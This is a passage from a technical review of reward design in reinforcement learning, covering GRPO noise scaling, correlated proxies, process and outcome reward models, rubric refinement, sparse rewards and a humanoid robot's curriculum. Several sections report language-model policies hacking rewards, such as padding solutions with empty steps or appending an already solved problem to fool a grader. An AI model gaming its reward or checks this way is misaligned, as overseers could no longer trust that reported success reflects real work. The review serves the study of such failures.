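where ρ is the correlation between the learned and the true reward, σ is the spread of the true reward and c is a constant. In the example above, ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.32 and σ to a quarter, so the gain shrinks to a tenth. The paper also measured correlations separately for each query, and for a substantial fraction of queries they were negative. Selecting more strongly on such a query makes the result worse, even if the average correlation is positive.

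### What dividing by the spread does to noise

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which gives even nearly constant rewards an update of ordinary size but also amplifies their noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true utility f plus noise with variance τ². The group's variance is then about Var(f) + τ², and dividing by its square root scales the sum of utility and noise to a standard size, regardless of how much of it is noise.

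A reward model whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 might score two groups of answers. The true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 in group A and 0.001 in group B. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, they are about 15 times smaller in group B than in group A, so B hardly affects the policy. With the division, both groups have the same influence, although noise makes up more than 99% of the reward variance in group B.

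Noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage, so that the learner makes a better-than-average answer less probable. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often this happens when a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. In a group of G answers, an answer whose true reward differs from the group's average by Δ receives the correct sign with probability

Φ( |Δ| / (τ√(1 − 1/G)) ),

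where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an answer whose Δ equals one standard deviation of quality, in a group of eight. With the reward model from the worked example, the sign is wrong 8% of the time over the wide range and 36% of the time in the narrow slice. These figures are optimistic, since most answers lie closer to the average than that.

The division changes how much each group counts but leaves all signs the same. If the noise is drawn afresh each time a judge scores an answer, it averages out over many updates, though learning is slower. The errors of a fixed reward model don't average out, because the same kind of answer gets the same undeserved bonus every time, and the division helps the policy learn to produce such answers faster.

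This is much less of a concern when rewards are 0 or 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of a group's rewards and d the average g of its successes minus the average g of its failures. The group's update is σ²·d without the division and σ·d with it, which follows from the formulas in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Dr. GRPO is a variant that omits the division. In a group of eight with both successes and failures, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

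*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend items, derives the same factor and shows how fractional rewards remove the limit. Suppose the reward for a recommendation is the share of 40 people who named the item. If only one list in a group contains a hit, and only one person named that item, the hit receives the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One training run with such rewards and per-group scaling diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, and the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. Its alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a single nearly uniform group doesn't receive a huge multiplier.

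Small differences are sometimes real, however. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that can attempt an answer or decline, where a valid attempt earns slightly more than declining. When every attempt in a group is valid, the rewards differ only by this margin, and the division turns it into a large push towards attempting. The algorithm treats a margin of 0.01 the same way whether the designers meant it as a tie-breaker or a judge's inconsistency produced it. This may be why the evidence on removing the division is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removal helped with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, per-group scaling improved results for a model with 2 billion parameters, even with fractional rewards.

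### A proxy defined by its correlation under a reference policy

A correlation is measured over a population, and in reinforcement learning that population changes with the policy. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, accounts for this by defining a proxy relative to a base policy, which represents the behaviour designers have in mind when they choose a reward. The base policy's occupancy measure gives, for every state and action, the share of time the policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over states and actions drawn from this measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

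One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. As long as the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained only to maximise average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block an on-ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour barely affected the correlation that made speed look like a sensible proxy.

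The true rewards in three of the environments (higher is better) show how much the proxies lost, and how much of the loss a penalty for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure prevented:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
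| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

These are the results for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

A theorem supports the penalty. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. Then

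(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy that has moved by χ² can gain at most √χ² standard deviations of proxy reward. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, where r is the correlation. The required fraction is 60% when r is 0.8 and 95% when r is 0.32, which leaves almost no room for movement that doesn't directly raise the proxy.

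The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy, but behaviour that is merely rare under the base policy can also be a problem. Suppose a proxy is perfect except on a set of actions that the base policy takes once in a million steps, where it is too high by 100 standard deviations. These errors add only 0.01 to a variance of 1, so the correlation is still about 0.995. Yet a policy that learns to take these actions all the time gains 100 standard deviations of proxy reward from the error.

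In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) call the correlation constraint "vacuous" for states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The true reward there could be arbitrarily bad and still be consistent with any correlation measured elsewhere. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Within the visited region, this gives a tighter bound than the original theorem, but algebra shows that the two bounds become positive at the same point.

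The method has to keep the policy within that region, and it relies on a network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits a given state and action than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered unvisited regions because this network had received too few updates. Training it more thoroughly reduced the problem. They detected no unvisited states in two environments, but suggest the network may have failed to detect them. They also know of no principled way to choose r, and the values that worked best for them ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

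Both methods aim to keep the trained policy performing better than the base policy, but they don't ensure that the proxy still separates the trained policy's better outputs from its worse ones. A policy can produce only familiar kinds of output and still concentrate on those the proxy scores highly. Among those outputs, restriction of range can remove most of the correlation between the proxy and the goal.

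### Influence and alignment

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives a formula that separates two requirements for a useful proxy: actions must affect it, and it must agree with the true reward about which actions are better. The formula is for a common training method that collects rollouts, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. For a given state, let π(a) be the probability of action a, Q(a) the chance of success after taking it, and V the average chance of success. The new policy takes action a with probability π(a)Q(a)/V. If the old policy chooses all later actions, the chance of success from that state rises by Var(Q)/V.

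If two actions succeed with chances of 0.495 and 0.505 and the policy picks each half the time, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. The method doesn't make the policy worse here, but it hardly changes it.

Now let a proxy decide which rollouts count as successful, and write Q̃ and Ṽ for the corresponding chances. The new policy is π(a)Q̃(a)/Ṽ, and its gain in true success is Cov(Q̃, Q)/Ṽ. Dividing this by the gain from the true criterion gives Russo's formula:

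(gain with proxy) / (gain with true criterion) = [ (SD(Q̃)/Ṽ) / (SD(Q)/V) ] · Corr(Q̃, Q).

The factor in square brackets compares how strongly the choice of action affects the two criteria, and the correlation measures their alignment. A proxy can therefore be better than the true criterion if the choice of action affects it more strongly. With an alignment of 0.32, as in the narrow slice above, the effect on the proxy would have to be about three times as strong for the proxy to be as good as the true criterion.

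Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 actions. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but are volatile, with most of their rewards near 0 or 1. The last one reliably earns about 0.9. At first the policy picks all of them equally often, for an average reward of 0.504. To make the arithmetic simple, give all the volatile actions the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5). One round of imitation then has the following effect:

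| What counts as success | Chance for the reliable action | Chance for a volatile action | New share of the reliable action | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw with probability equal to the reward | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The first criterion preserves the true objective. The threshold of 0.8 does better because volatile actions rarely pass it, while the reliable one nearly always does. At 0.99 the proxy still distinguishes between actions and changes the policy, but it favours volatile actions over the reliable one, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The size of the policy change therefore shows how strongly the proxy influences learning, but not whether the proxy is aligned with the true objective.

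### Errors among the best outputs

Training moves a policy towards outputs with high scores, so a reward model's errors on those outputs matter more as training proceeds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantify this effect in *Chasing the Tail*. They express true reward as a percentile, so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. An output's true reward then equals its win rate, the chance that it is better than a random output of the starting policy. They assume that the reward model's score, the proxy, is a function f of the true reward and is spread evenly as well. Training maximises the proxy minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. The exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(proxy/β).

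Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends on β but not on f, and the win rate of the trained policy is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

Here u is the proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an output with that score. The weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the score, so at β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the top tenth by proxy score and less than 1% from the bottom half. A proxy that ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly comes close to the ideal win rate at moderate KL, even if it misgrades all the others.

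The limit of very strong optimisation, where β goes to zero, separates an uninformative reward from a misleading one. Suppose first that the proxy is correct on the lower nine tenths of outputs but gives all of the top tenth the same score. The policy ends up choosing among these as it did at the start, so their true rewards are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and the win rate is 0.95. If the proxy instead reverses the order within the top tenth, the policy concentrates on the output with the highest score, which is the worst of that group, and the win rate is 0.90. The same reasoning covers larger shares:

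| Share of outputs affected, counted from the top | Win rate if the proxy ties them | Win rate if the proxy reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The starting policy has a win rate of 0.50, and optimizing a perfect proxy would raise it to 1. A tie at the top reduces the possible improvement but never makes the policy worse. A reversal reduces the improvement by twice as much, and makes the policy worse than it was at the start if it affects more than half of the outputs.

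With the top tenth tied, the policy stops moving at a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, because the proxy gives all the remaining outputs the same reward. With the top tenth reversed, the win rate climbs to about 0.925 and then falls back to 0.90 while the proxy reward keeps rising. If the proxy instead orders the top tenth at random, the reward varies widely in that range but is of no use. The average win rate is 0.95, as with a tie, but the policy keeps moving until it settles on whichever output has the highest proxy score.

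The theorem leaves out some of the difficulty. It assumes that the proxy is a function of the true reward, so equally good outputs always receive the same score and the proxy cannot give extra credit for length or a confident tone. The formula also describes only the final result of exact optimisation. A learner that works from samples starts with mediocre outputs, so its early progress depends on how well the reward model ranks them.

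Zhang and colleagues use rubrics to improve a reward among the best answers. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Good answers often tie because they meet the same criteria. The method collects candidate answers from strong models, scores them with the current rubric and takes the top two. A language model then identifies what distinguishes these two, and the method adds that difference to the rubric as a criterion. In one medical example, two tied answers received different scores once the rubric included a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating the procedure allows the method to compare better and better answers.

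The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on such rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B. On general prompts, the model won 5.2% of comparisons before training. It won 31.3% after training with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and 39.7% with rubrics refined on four pairs of strong and varied answers. On medical prompts, the figures were 10.8%, 21.7% and 34.4%. In longer training runs, win rates under the initial rubrics peaked early and then dropped, while those under the refined rubrics stayed high much longer.

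GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the win rates partly reflect how well the policy learned that model's preferences. The researchers chose this arrangement so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge would not affect the comparison. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the refined ones. Part of the benefit may come from information in the strong models' answers. Imitating such answers directly gave a win rate of 35.9% on general prompts, higher than training on the initial rubrics did.

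The most telling comparison is between rubrics refined on one pair of merely good answers and rubrics refined on one pair of excellent answers. The researchers measured how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of weak outputs, which they took from the untrained policy, and on pairs of strong outputs, which they took from Qwen3-8B:

| Rubric | Accuracy on weak outputs | Accuracy on strong outputs | Win rate after training |
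|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| Refined on one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |

The rubrics from excellent pairs were slightly less accurate on the outputs where training began, yet they produced the better policy. This agrees with the theorem, although it is one comparison with small differences in accuracy. The researchers counted every tie as an error, so an accuracy of 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. It also means the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from breaking ties and how much from correcting wrong rankings, which have different consequences.

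### Learned rewards beside an answer key

Learned rewards can be redundant too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with known answers. They combined a reward for correct final answers with one of two learned rewards. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that a whole solution is correct, and a process reward model scores each step separately. Both had helped pick the best of several answers at test time, when no answer key is available.

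| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Correctness | 30.58% |
| Correctness and outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Correctness and process reward model, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Correctness and process reward model, with both fixes | 31.44% |

Gao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the missing effect of the outcome model: it estimates correctness, which the answer key already measures exactly. The covariance identity makes this precise. Write the outcome model's score as a + b·c + e, where c is correctness and e is the part of the score that is uncorrelated with c over the policy's outputs. Adding the score with weight α changes the gradient from Cov(c, g) to

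(1 + αb) Cov(c, g) + α Cov(e, g).

The first term is the old gradient with a larger step size, so anything new has to come from e, the outcome model's errors about correctness.

Those mistakes could be useful when all answers to a question are wrong, because c is then constant and only e varies. If the outcome model gives higher scores to wrong answers that are nearly right, e provides partial credit. The unchanged accuracy suggests that this helped little here, but the experiment didn't examine such questions separately. At test time c isn't available, which explains how the outcome model can be valuable for picking answers but worthless in training. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), too, reward models fitted to off-policy data did well at picking answers but lagged behind in PPO training.

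The process reward model did add something new, and the policy exploited it. The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the process model scored this padding between 0.12 and 0.20, well below the 0.93 to 0.98 it gave the genuine steps. But the rewards were summed over all steps, so any step with a positive score raised the total. That solution's total was 146, while a correct answer had a weight of only 5 in the experiments. This resembles the problem with the per-step bonus on the ten-step lock.

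Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from every step's score and sets positive results to zero. Rewards are then zero or negative, so extra steps can never raise the total. Their Delta method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. These rewards sum to the first step's score, so padding has no effect on the total. Standardising the process rewards, as earlier work had done, only delayed the collapse. Accuracy fell from 29.66% after two epochs to 12.36% after five.

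With both fixes, accuracy was 0.86 points higher than with the correctness reward alone. A difference this small would mean little on one model, but the researchers repeated the comparison on five others with up to 7 billion parameters. The additional reward helped on every measure for every model, except for one measure on one model.

Later work has confirmed that step-by-step rewards are easy to exploit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes them as noisier than outcome rewards and notes the same padding with empty steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that policies learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that a conventional process model scored highly. The exploitation began substantially later with a process model trained without step labels.

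In *ScalePRM* (2025), when the learned reward models judged only the outcome, some policies reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps. One trick was to append a different, already solved problem, which the reward model accepted in place of the real one. When the reward combined the average score of the steps with a verdict on the whole solution, solutions grew longer, and the solution to one problem went from 19 steps to 39. Yet a policy trained on a process-aware reward outperformed one trained on true correctness on every benchmark in the study. A learned reward can therefore be useful even when an answer key is available. The key gives every right answer one score and every wrong answer another, so a reward that reliably distinguishes between answers within either group can still teach the policy something.

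## Goals not yet reached and goals already met

An answer key gives every attempt at a problem the same reward when all of them fail or all succeed. Both cases are common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with groups of eight answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. All eight answers were wrong in 24.8% of the groups and right in 15.2%. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 28% and 45% of groups had identical rewards, although the researchers had deliberately chosen problems of intermediate difficulty.

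The reward contributes nothing to the update when a policy always fails or always succeeds. A policy that always fails still has to learn the task, and the reward would become informative if the policy improved a little. Once a policy always succeeds, this reward can't improve it further, even if it has other faults.

### A target that is hard to hit

In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analyse two reasons a learner may rarely see a high reward. Rewards are sparse in space if few actions earn them, and sparse in time if they arrive only after a long sequence of actions.

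In their task, a learner pursues a target in a space of D dimensions. It picks a sequence of M velocities, one per time step, and the episode ends wherever these carry it. It pays a small cost for effort and earns a reward that depends on its final position x and the target's position f:

A · (κ/2π)^(D/2) · exp(−κ‖x − f‖²/2).

A sets the overall size of the reward, and κ sets its sparsity, because the learner has to end within about 1/√κ of the target to get much reward. Raising κ narrows the rewarded region and makes the peak higher, so the total reward over the whole space stays the same.

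The learner adds random noise to its velocities and follows the exact policy gradient. Leaving the effort cost aside, its average endpoint approaches the target at a speed proportional to

d · exp(−d²/2),

where d is the distance to the target in units of an effective width. The square of this width is 1/κ plus the variance that the noise adds to the endpoint. The exponential factor reflects how often the noise carries an attempt into the rewarded region, and beyond d = 1 it shrinks much faster than d grows. The formulas give these values, relative to a start at one width, for learning that ends a tenth of a width from the target:

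| Starting distance in widths | Initial speed | Learning time | Learning time with adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 86 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.00000015 | 750,000 | 47 |

Narrowing the rewarded region has much the same effect as moving the target away. For a learner in one dimension, three widths from the target and with very little noise, quadrupling κ halves the width and doubles the height of the peak, but learning takes about 15,000 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with D, since every dimension adds its own error to the distance.

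The last column of the table describes a learner that widens its noise in the direction of the target until d equals 1. Its learning time then grows with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially, but the learner must know where the target is. Vastola and Rajan also describe a case where ordinary training has a similar effect. If the target's position depends on features that vary strongly between episodes, a learner that responds wrongly to them scatters its endpoints. Training at first increases this scatter along the line to the target, so more attempts hit it.

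The number of time steps hardly matters in this task. The reward depends only on the endpoint, which is the sum of all the moves. If the endpoint should be further left, every move should go a little further left, so a single reward at the end pushes all M moves in the correct direction. The equation for the average endpoint doesn't contain M, provided the initial spread of endpoints is the same for short and long sequences.

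The delay adds a second phase of learning. A straight path and a crooked path to the same endpoint earn the same reward for reaching the target, so this reward gives the learner no reason to prefer either. Only the effort penalty differs. It is lower for the straight path, so the learner straightens its path after it has found the target. This phase is slower than the final approach to the target, but the remaining error still shrinks exponentially.

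### When longer sequences are harder

The paper's title is too general for tasks like the ten-step lock. Vastola and Rajan limit their claim to a setting in which the target doesn't react to the learner, the policy is linear and each time step has its own parameters. Moves in the pursuit task can also compensate for one another. A step too far to the right does little harm if a later step goes left, whereas a single wrong action ends an attempt at the lock.

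*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of states with a reward at the far end. It proves that, for some poor policies, the exact gradient and many of the higher derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the chain, so a method that also used curvature would gain little extra information. More rollouts would improve the estimate of the gradient but would not make the gradient larger.

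*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task consists of L steps, and only the final answer earns a reward. Beyond a critical length, the untrained network guesses correctly at a rate of about 1/d, where d is the number of possible answers, but its gradient is of order d^(−Ω(L)), which is exponentially small in L. The rewards vary between rollouts but carry almost no information, because a lucky guess is nearly unrelated to whether the network handled the steps correctly.

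Longer sequences slow learning when each step adds another condition for success. The lock rewards only one of 1,024 sequences, so its reward is sparse across possible sequences as well as in time. In the pursuit task, longer sequences offer more ways to reach the same endpoint, and the rewarded region doesn't shrink.

### More constraints, less usable reward

Conditions can also multiply without any sequence of actions. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (Cabral, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to turn a description of a geometric figure into exact coordinates. A checker measures how far the answer violates each constraint, such as two lines being perpendicular. Easy problems have about 8 constraints and hard ones about 16. An obvious reward is exp(−S/10), where S is the sum of the squared violations.

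Suppose that each of C violations can lie anywhere between 0 and M. The reward exceeds a given threshold only if the combined violation is below some radius R, which doesn't depend on C. The share of all possible combinations that meet this condition is at most

(R/M)^C.

If R is half of M, this is 1 in 256 for 8 constraints and 1 in 65,536 for 16. A trained language model doesn't produce random violations, as Cabral and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem describes a tendency and can't predict how often a real model earns a usable reward.

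On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined reward was below 0.1 for 60% of the 3,893 solutions that met some constraints but not all. An additive reward, which scores each constraint separately and averages the results, was between 0.1 and 0.9 for 97% of them. If a figure meets 14 of 16 constraints exactly and misses the other two by 4 units each, the combined reward is 0.04 and the additive reward is 0.875.

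A score near zero can still carry information, because GRPO enlarges small differences within a group. The most information is lost in groups where one answer scores well, because the remaining answers then receive nearly the same advantage. Similarly, the theorem about the additive reward shows that this reward is almost always above a fixed threshold, but learning depends on how much the reward varies, which the theorem doesn't address.

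The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. Some included a bonus for meeting every constraint and a penalty for degenerate figures, such as one with all its points in the same place:

| Reward used in training | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18% |
| 1 if every constraint is met, otherwise 0 | 35% |
| Combined reward alone | 10% |
| Additive reward alone | 9% |
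| Combined reward with bonus and penalty | 18% |
| Additive reward with bonus and penalty | 41% |

The additive reward on its own did worse than no training, although it varied on nearly all partly correct solutions. A solution that meets 14 of the 16 constraints already gets most of the maximum reward, so fixing the last two adds little. Each row comes from one training run and 100 problems, so the six-point lead over the plain success reward is weak evidence. The gap between the two versions with a bonus, 41% against 18%, is more convincing.

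### Problems at the edge of the learner's ability

In training, it matters a great deal whether a policy rarely solves a problem or never solves it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, left their smaller models out of experiments on graph problems because these models failed all 16 attempts. The same kind of problem gave a usable reward for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

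Prompts labelled unlearnable may rarely fail completely over a whole training run. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts that earlier work had given this label. In five GRPO runs, 68.2% of the groups for these prompts had constant rewards, compared with 53.2% for prompts labelled learnable and 21.3% for easy ones. But all 156 prompts produced at least one group with mixed rewards. Thirty-five of them had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so constant rewards can't fully explain their slow improvement.

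A rare success can also reinforce bad behavior. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on single problems. On one hard geometry problem, the policy sometimes wrote only the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. GRPO gives a lone success extra weight, so this behavior quickly became more common. Within 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on other hard problems improved the model, so the result depends on what kind of attempt happens to succeed first.

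### Training on problems without reward variance

The same paper tested training on problems that provide no contrast between successes and failures. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and selected 190 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either every time or never. When they trained the model on these problems with GRPO, the advantages vanished and the penalty for moving away from the starting model dominated the update, although the paper's default weight for this penalty was only 0.001.

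The penalty can't move the policy by itself, because its gradient is zero while the policy matches the starting model. Some groups could still be mixed despite the selection. At the highest success rate that is plausible after 512 failures, about one in 22 groups of eight would contain a success. The 190 problems combine those always solved with those never solved, so the experiment can't show whether the few remaining updates came mainly from one kind.

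### How a reward wears out

Improving a policy also changes which rewards are constant. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 16,882 steps of a GRPO run on MATH with eight answers per group. The share of steps with constant rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. These figures count uniform failure and uniform success together. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone interfaces, found that groups with nearly constant rewards were most concentrated at average rewards close to 1.

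Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, call a prompt saturated if all eight sampled answers are correct. During training they repeatedly checked the remaining prompts and moved newly saturated ones into a separate pool. By step 80 this pool had gained 443 prompts, and accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics benchmark, had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. The run used a method that adds deliberately wrong answers to saturated groups to restore mixed outcomes, so the rise in accuracy is not evidence of what ordinary GRPO would have achieved with the same prompts.

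In a separate experiment, ordinary GRPO on about 4,300 initially saturated prompts raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The models may have improved because a model that answers a prompt correctly eight times can still get it wrong later. With a 95% success rate, a model gets all eight answers right about two times in three, but about a third of its later groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers.

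Rahman and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy improves before and after its training reward levels off. They define the saturation step as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. Training on eight mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.7 percentage points before saturation at step 302, and by at most 1.5 points afterwards. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has less mathematical training, gained 32.1 points before saturation at step 170 and at most 0.9 points afterwards.

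A model can saturate on its training problems without acquiring the intended skill. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 training steps, having gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. Its intermediate reasoning steps often failed to support its final answers, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that it had largely memorised the problems. The reward stopped distinguishing between its answers before it could learn much that carried over to new problems. Models can also keep improving after saturation. On one graph task, a model from the same family gained 10.1 points before saturation and up to 7.1 afterwards.

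### A humanoid that crept forward

The bell-shaped reward in the pursuit task is nearly flat far from the target, and it is also flat at its peak. The flat peak does little harm in this task because only a small effort penalty pulls the learner away from it. The pull away from the peak is stronger for a walking robot.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall to walk, stand and follow commands. Training used PPO and took 13,500 iterations over four stages. The measurements come from one lineage of policies on one simulated robot with one random seed, so they show that the failures described below can occur, but not how often.

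The robot received a command for its speed and a reward for matching it. When the command was zero, a speed v earned exp(−v²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the bell. Let h(v) stand for every other effect of drifting forward on the robot's reward. Stepping slightly forward may make balancing easier, for example, in which case h increases with v at first. The total and its slope are

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + h(v),

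f′(v) = −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²) + h′(v).

At v = 0 the first term of the slope is zero, so f′(0) = h′(0). If h′(0) is positive, the robot earns more reward by drifting slightly than by standing still, because at small speeds the bell falls by only about v²/σ² while the benefit grows in proportion to v. If h is roughly a straight line with a small slope, the best speed is about σ²h′(0)/2. With σ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.4, that is a drift of 5 centimetres per second.

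Making the bell narrower or giving it more weight would reduce the drift but not remove it, because the slope at the peak would still be zero. Bora instead added a cost of λ|v| whenever the command was zero. The slope just to the right of zero then becomes h′(0) − λ, so standing still is at least a local optimum if λ exceeds h′(0). With λ = 1.5 and a weight of 1 for the bell, the two terms penalise drift as follows:

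| Drift | Loss from the bell | Loss from the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.20 m/s | 0.148 | 0.30 |

Before the change, the policy crept forward on every zero command. Afterwards, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. Bora gives no measured speed for the earlier policy, only a calculation that the bell-shaped reward is still 0.85 at 0.2 metres per second, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

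### A joint without a reward

For rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on twisting at the waist because the penalty came from the configuration of another robot, which turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit in every step. The joint had no reward term of its own, so its position depended on its incidental effects on balance and walking. If such an effect grows steadily in one direction, the best position is at the end of the joint's range.

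The problem was not visible in the training statistics. The twisted policy had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell in fewer episodes (2.8% compared with 5.3%). The reward omitted something the designer wanted, as in Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot that had no reason to clean the kitchen. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and a reward for matching it. Its average error at the end of each stage was between 0.057 and 0.067 radians, or 3 to 4 degrees.

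### A test that everyone passes

A curriculum changes the operating range by making the task harder as the learner improves. Bora used one to teach the robot to stand on one leg while lifting the other. The required lift increased whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. All seven increases came 41 to 44 iterations apart, close to the fastest possible pace of about one every 42, even though the robot kept both feet on the ground.

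Because the error was averaged over joints and time, the robot passed the test even though its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians). The logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07. If one joint out of ten misses by an angle e during 30% of the motion, it adds 0.03e to the average, so that joint would have to miss by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, to fail the test by itself. Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

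Bora explains the problem with information theory: a decision that is always the same has zero entropy, so it has zero mutual information with the learner's competence, and the curriculum behaves like a fixed timetable. A learner that had mastered each level would have produced the same record. The absence of refusals therefore shows that the promotions are no evidence of skill, but not that the test is defective. Bora's replacement test uses the largest error among the joints that move and requires the lifted foot to carry almost no weight.

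A test that is impossible to pass is equally uninformative. One version required the foot to be off the ground for 50% of the swing, but the reference motion achieved only about 30% at half its full height. The original reference motion was also physically impossible, because it placed the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration failed to produce a one-legged stance. After Bora corrected the motion and fed it directly to the joints, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout, without any learned adjustment.

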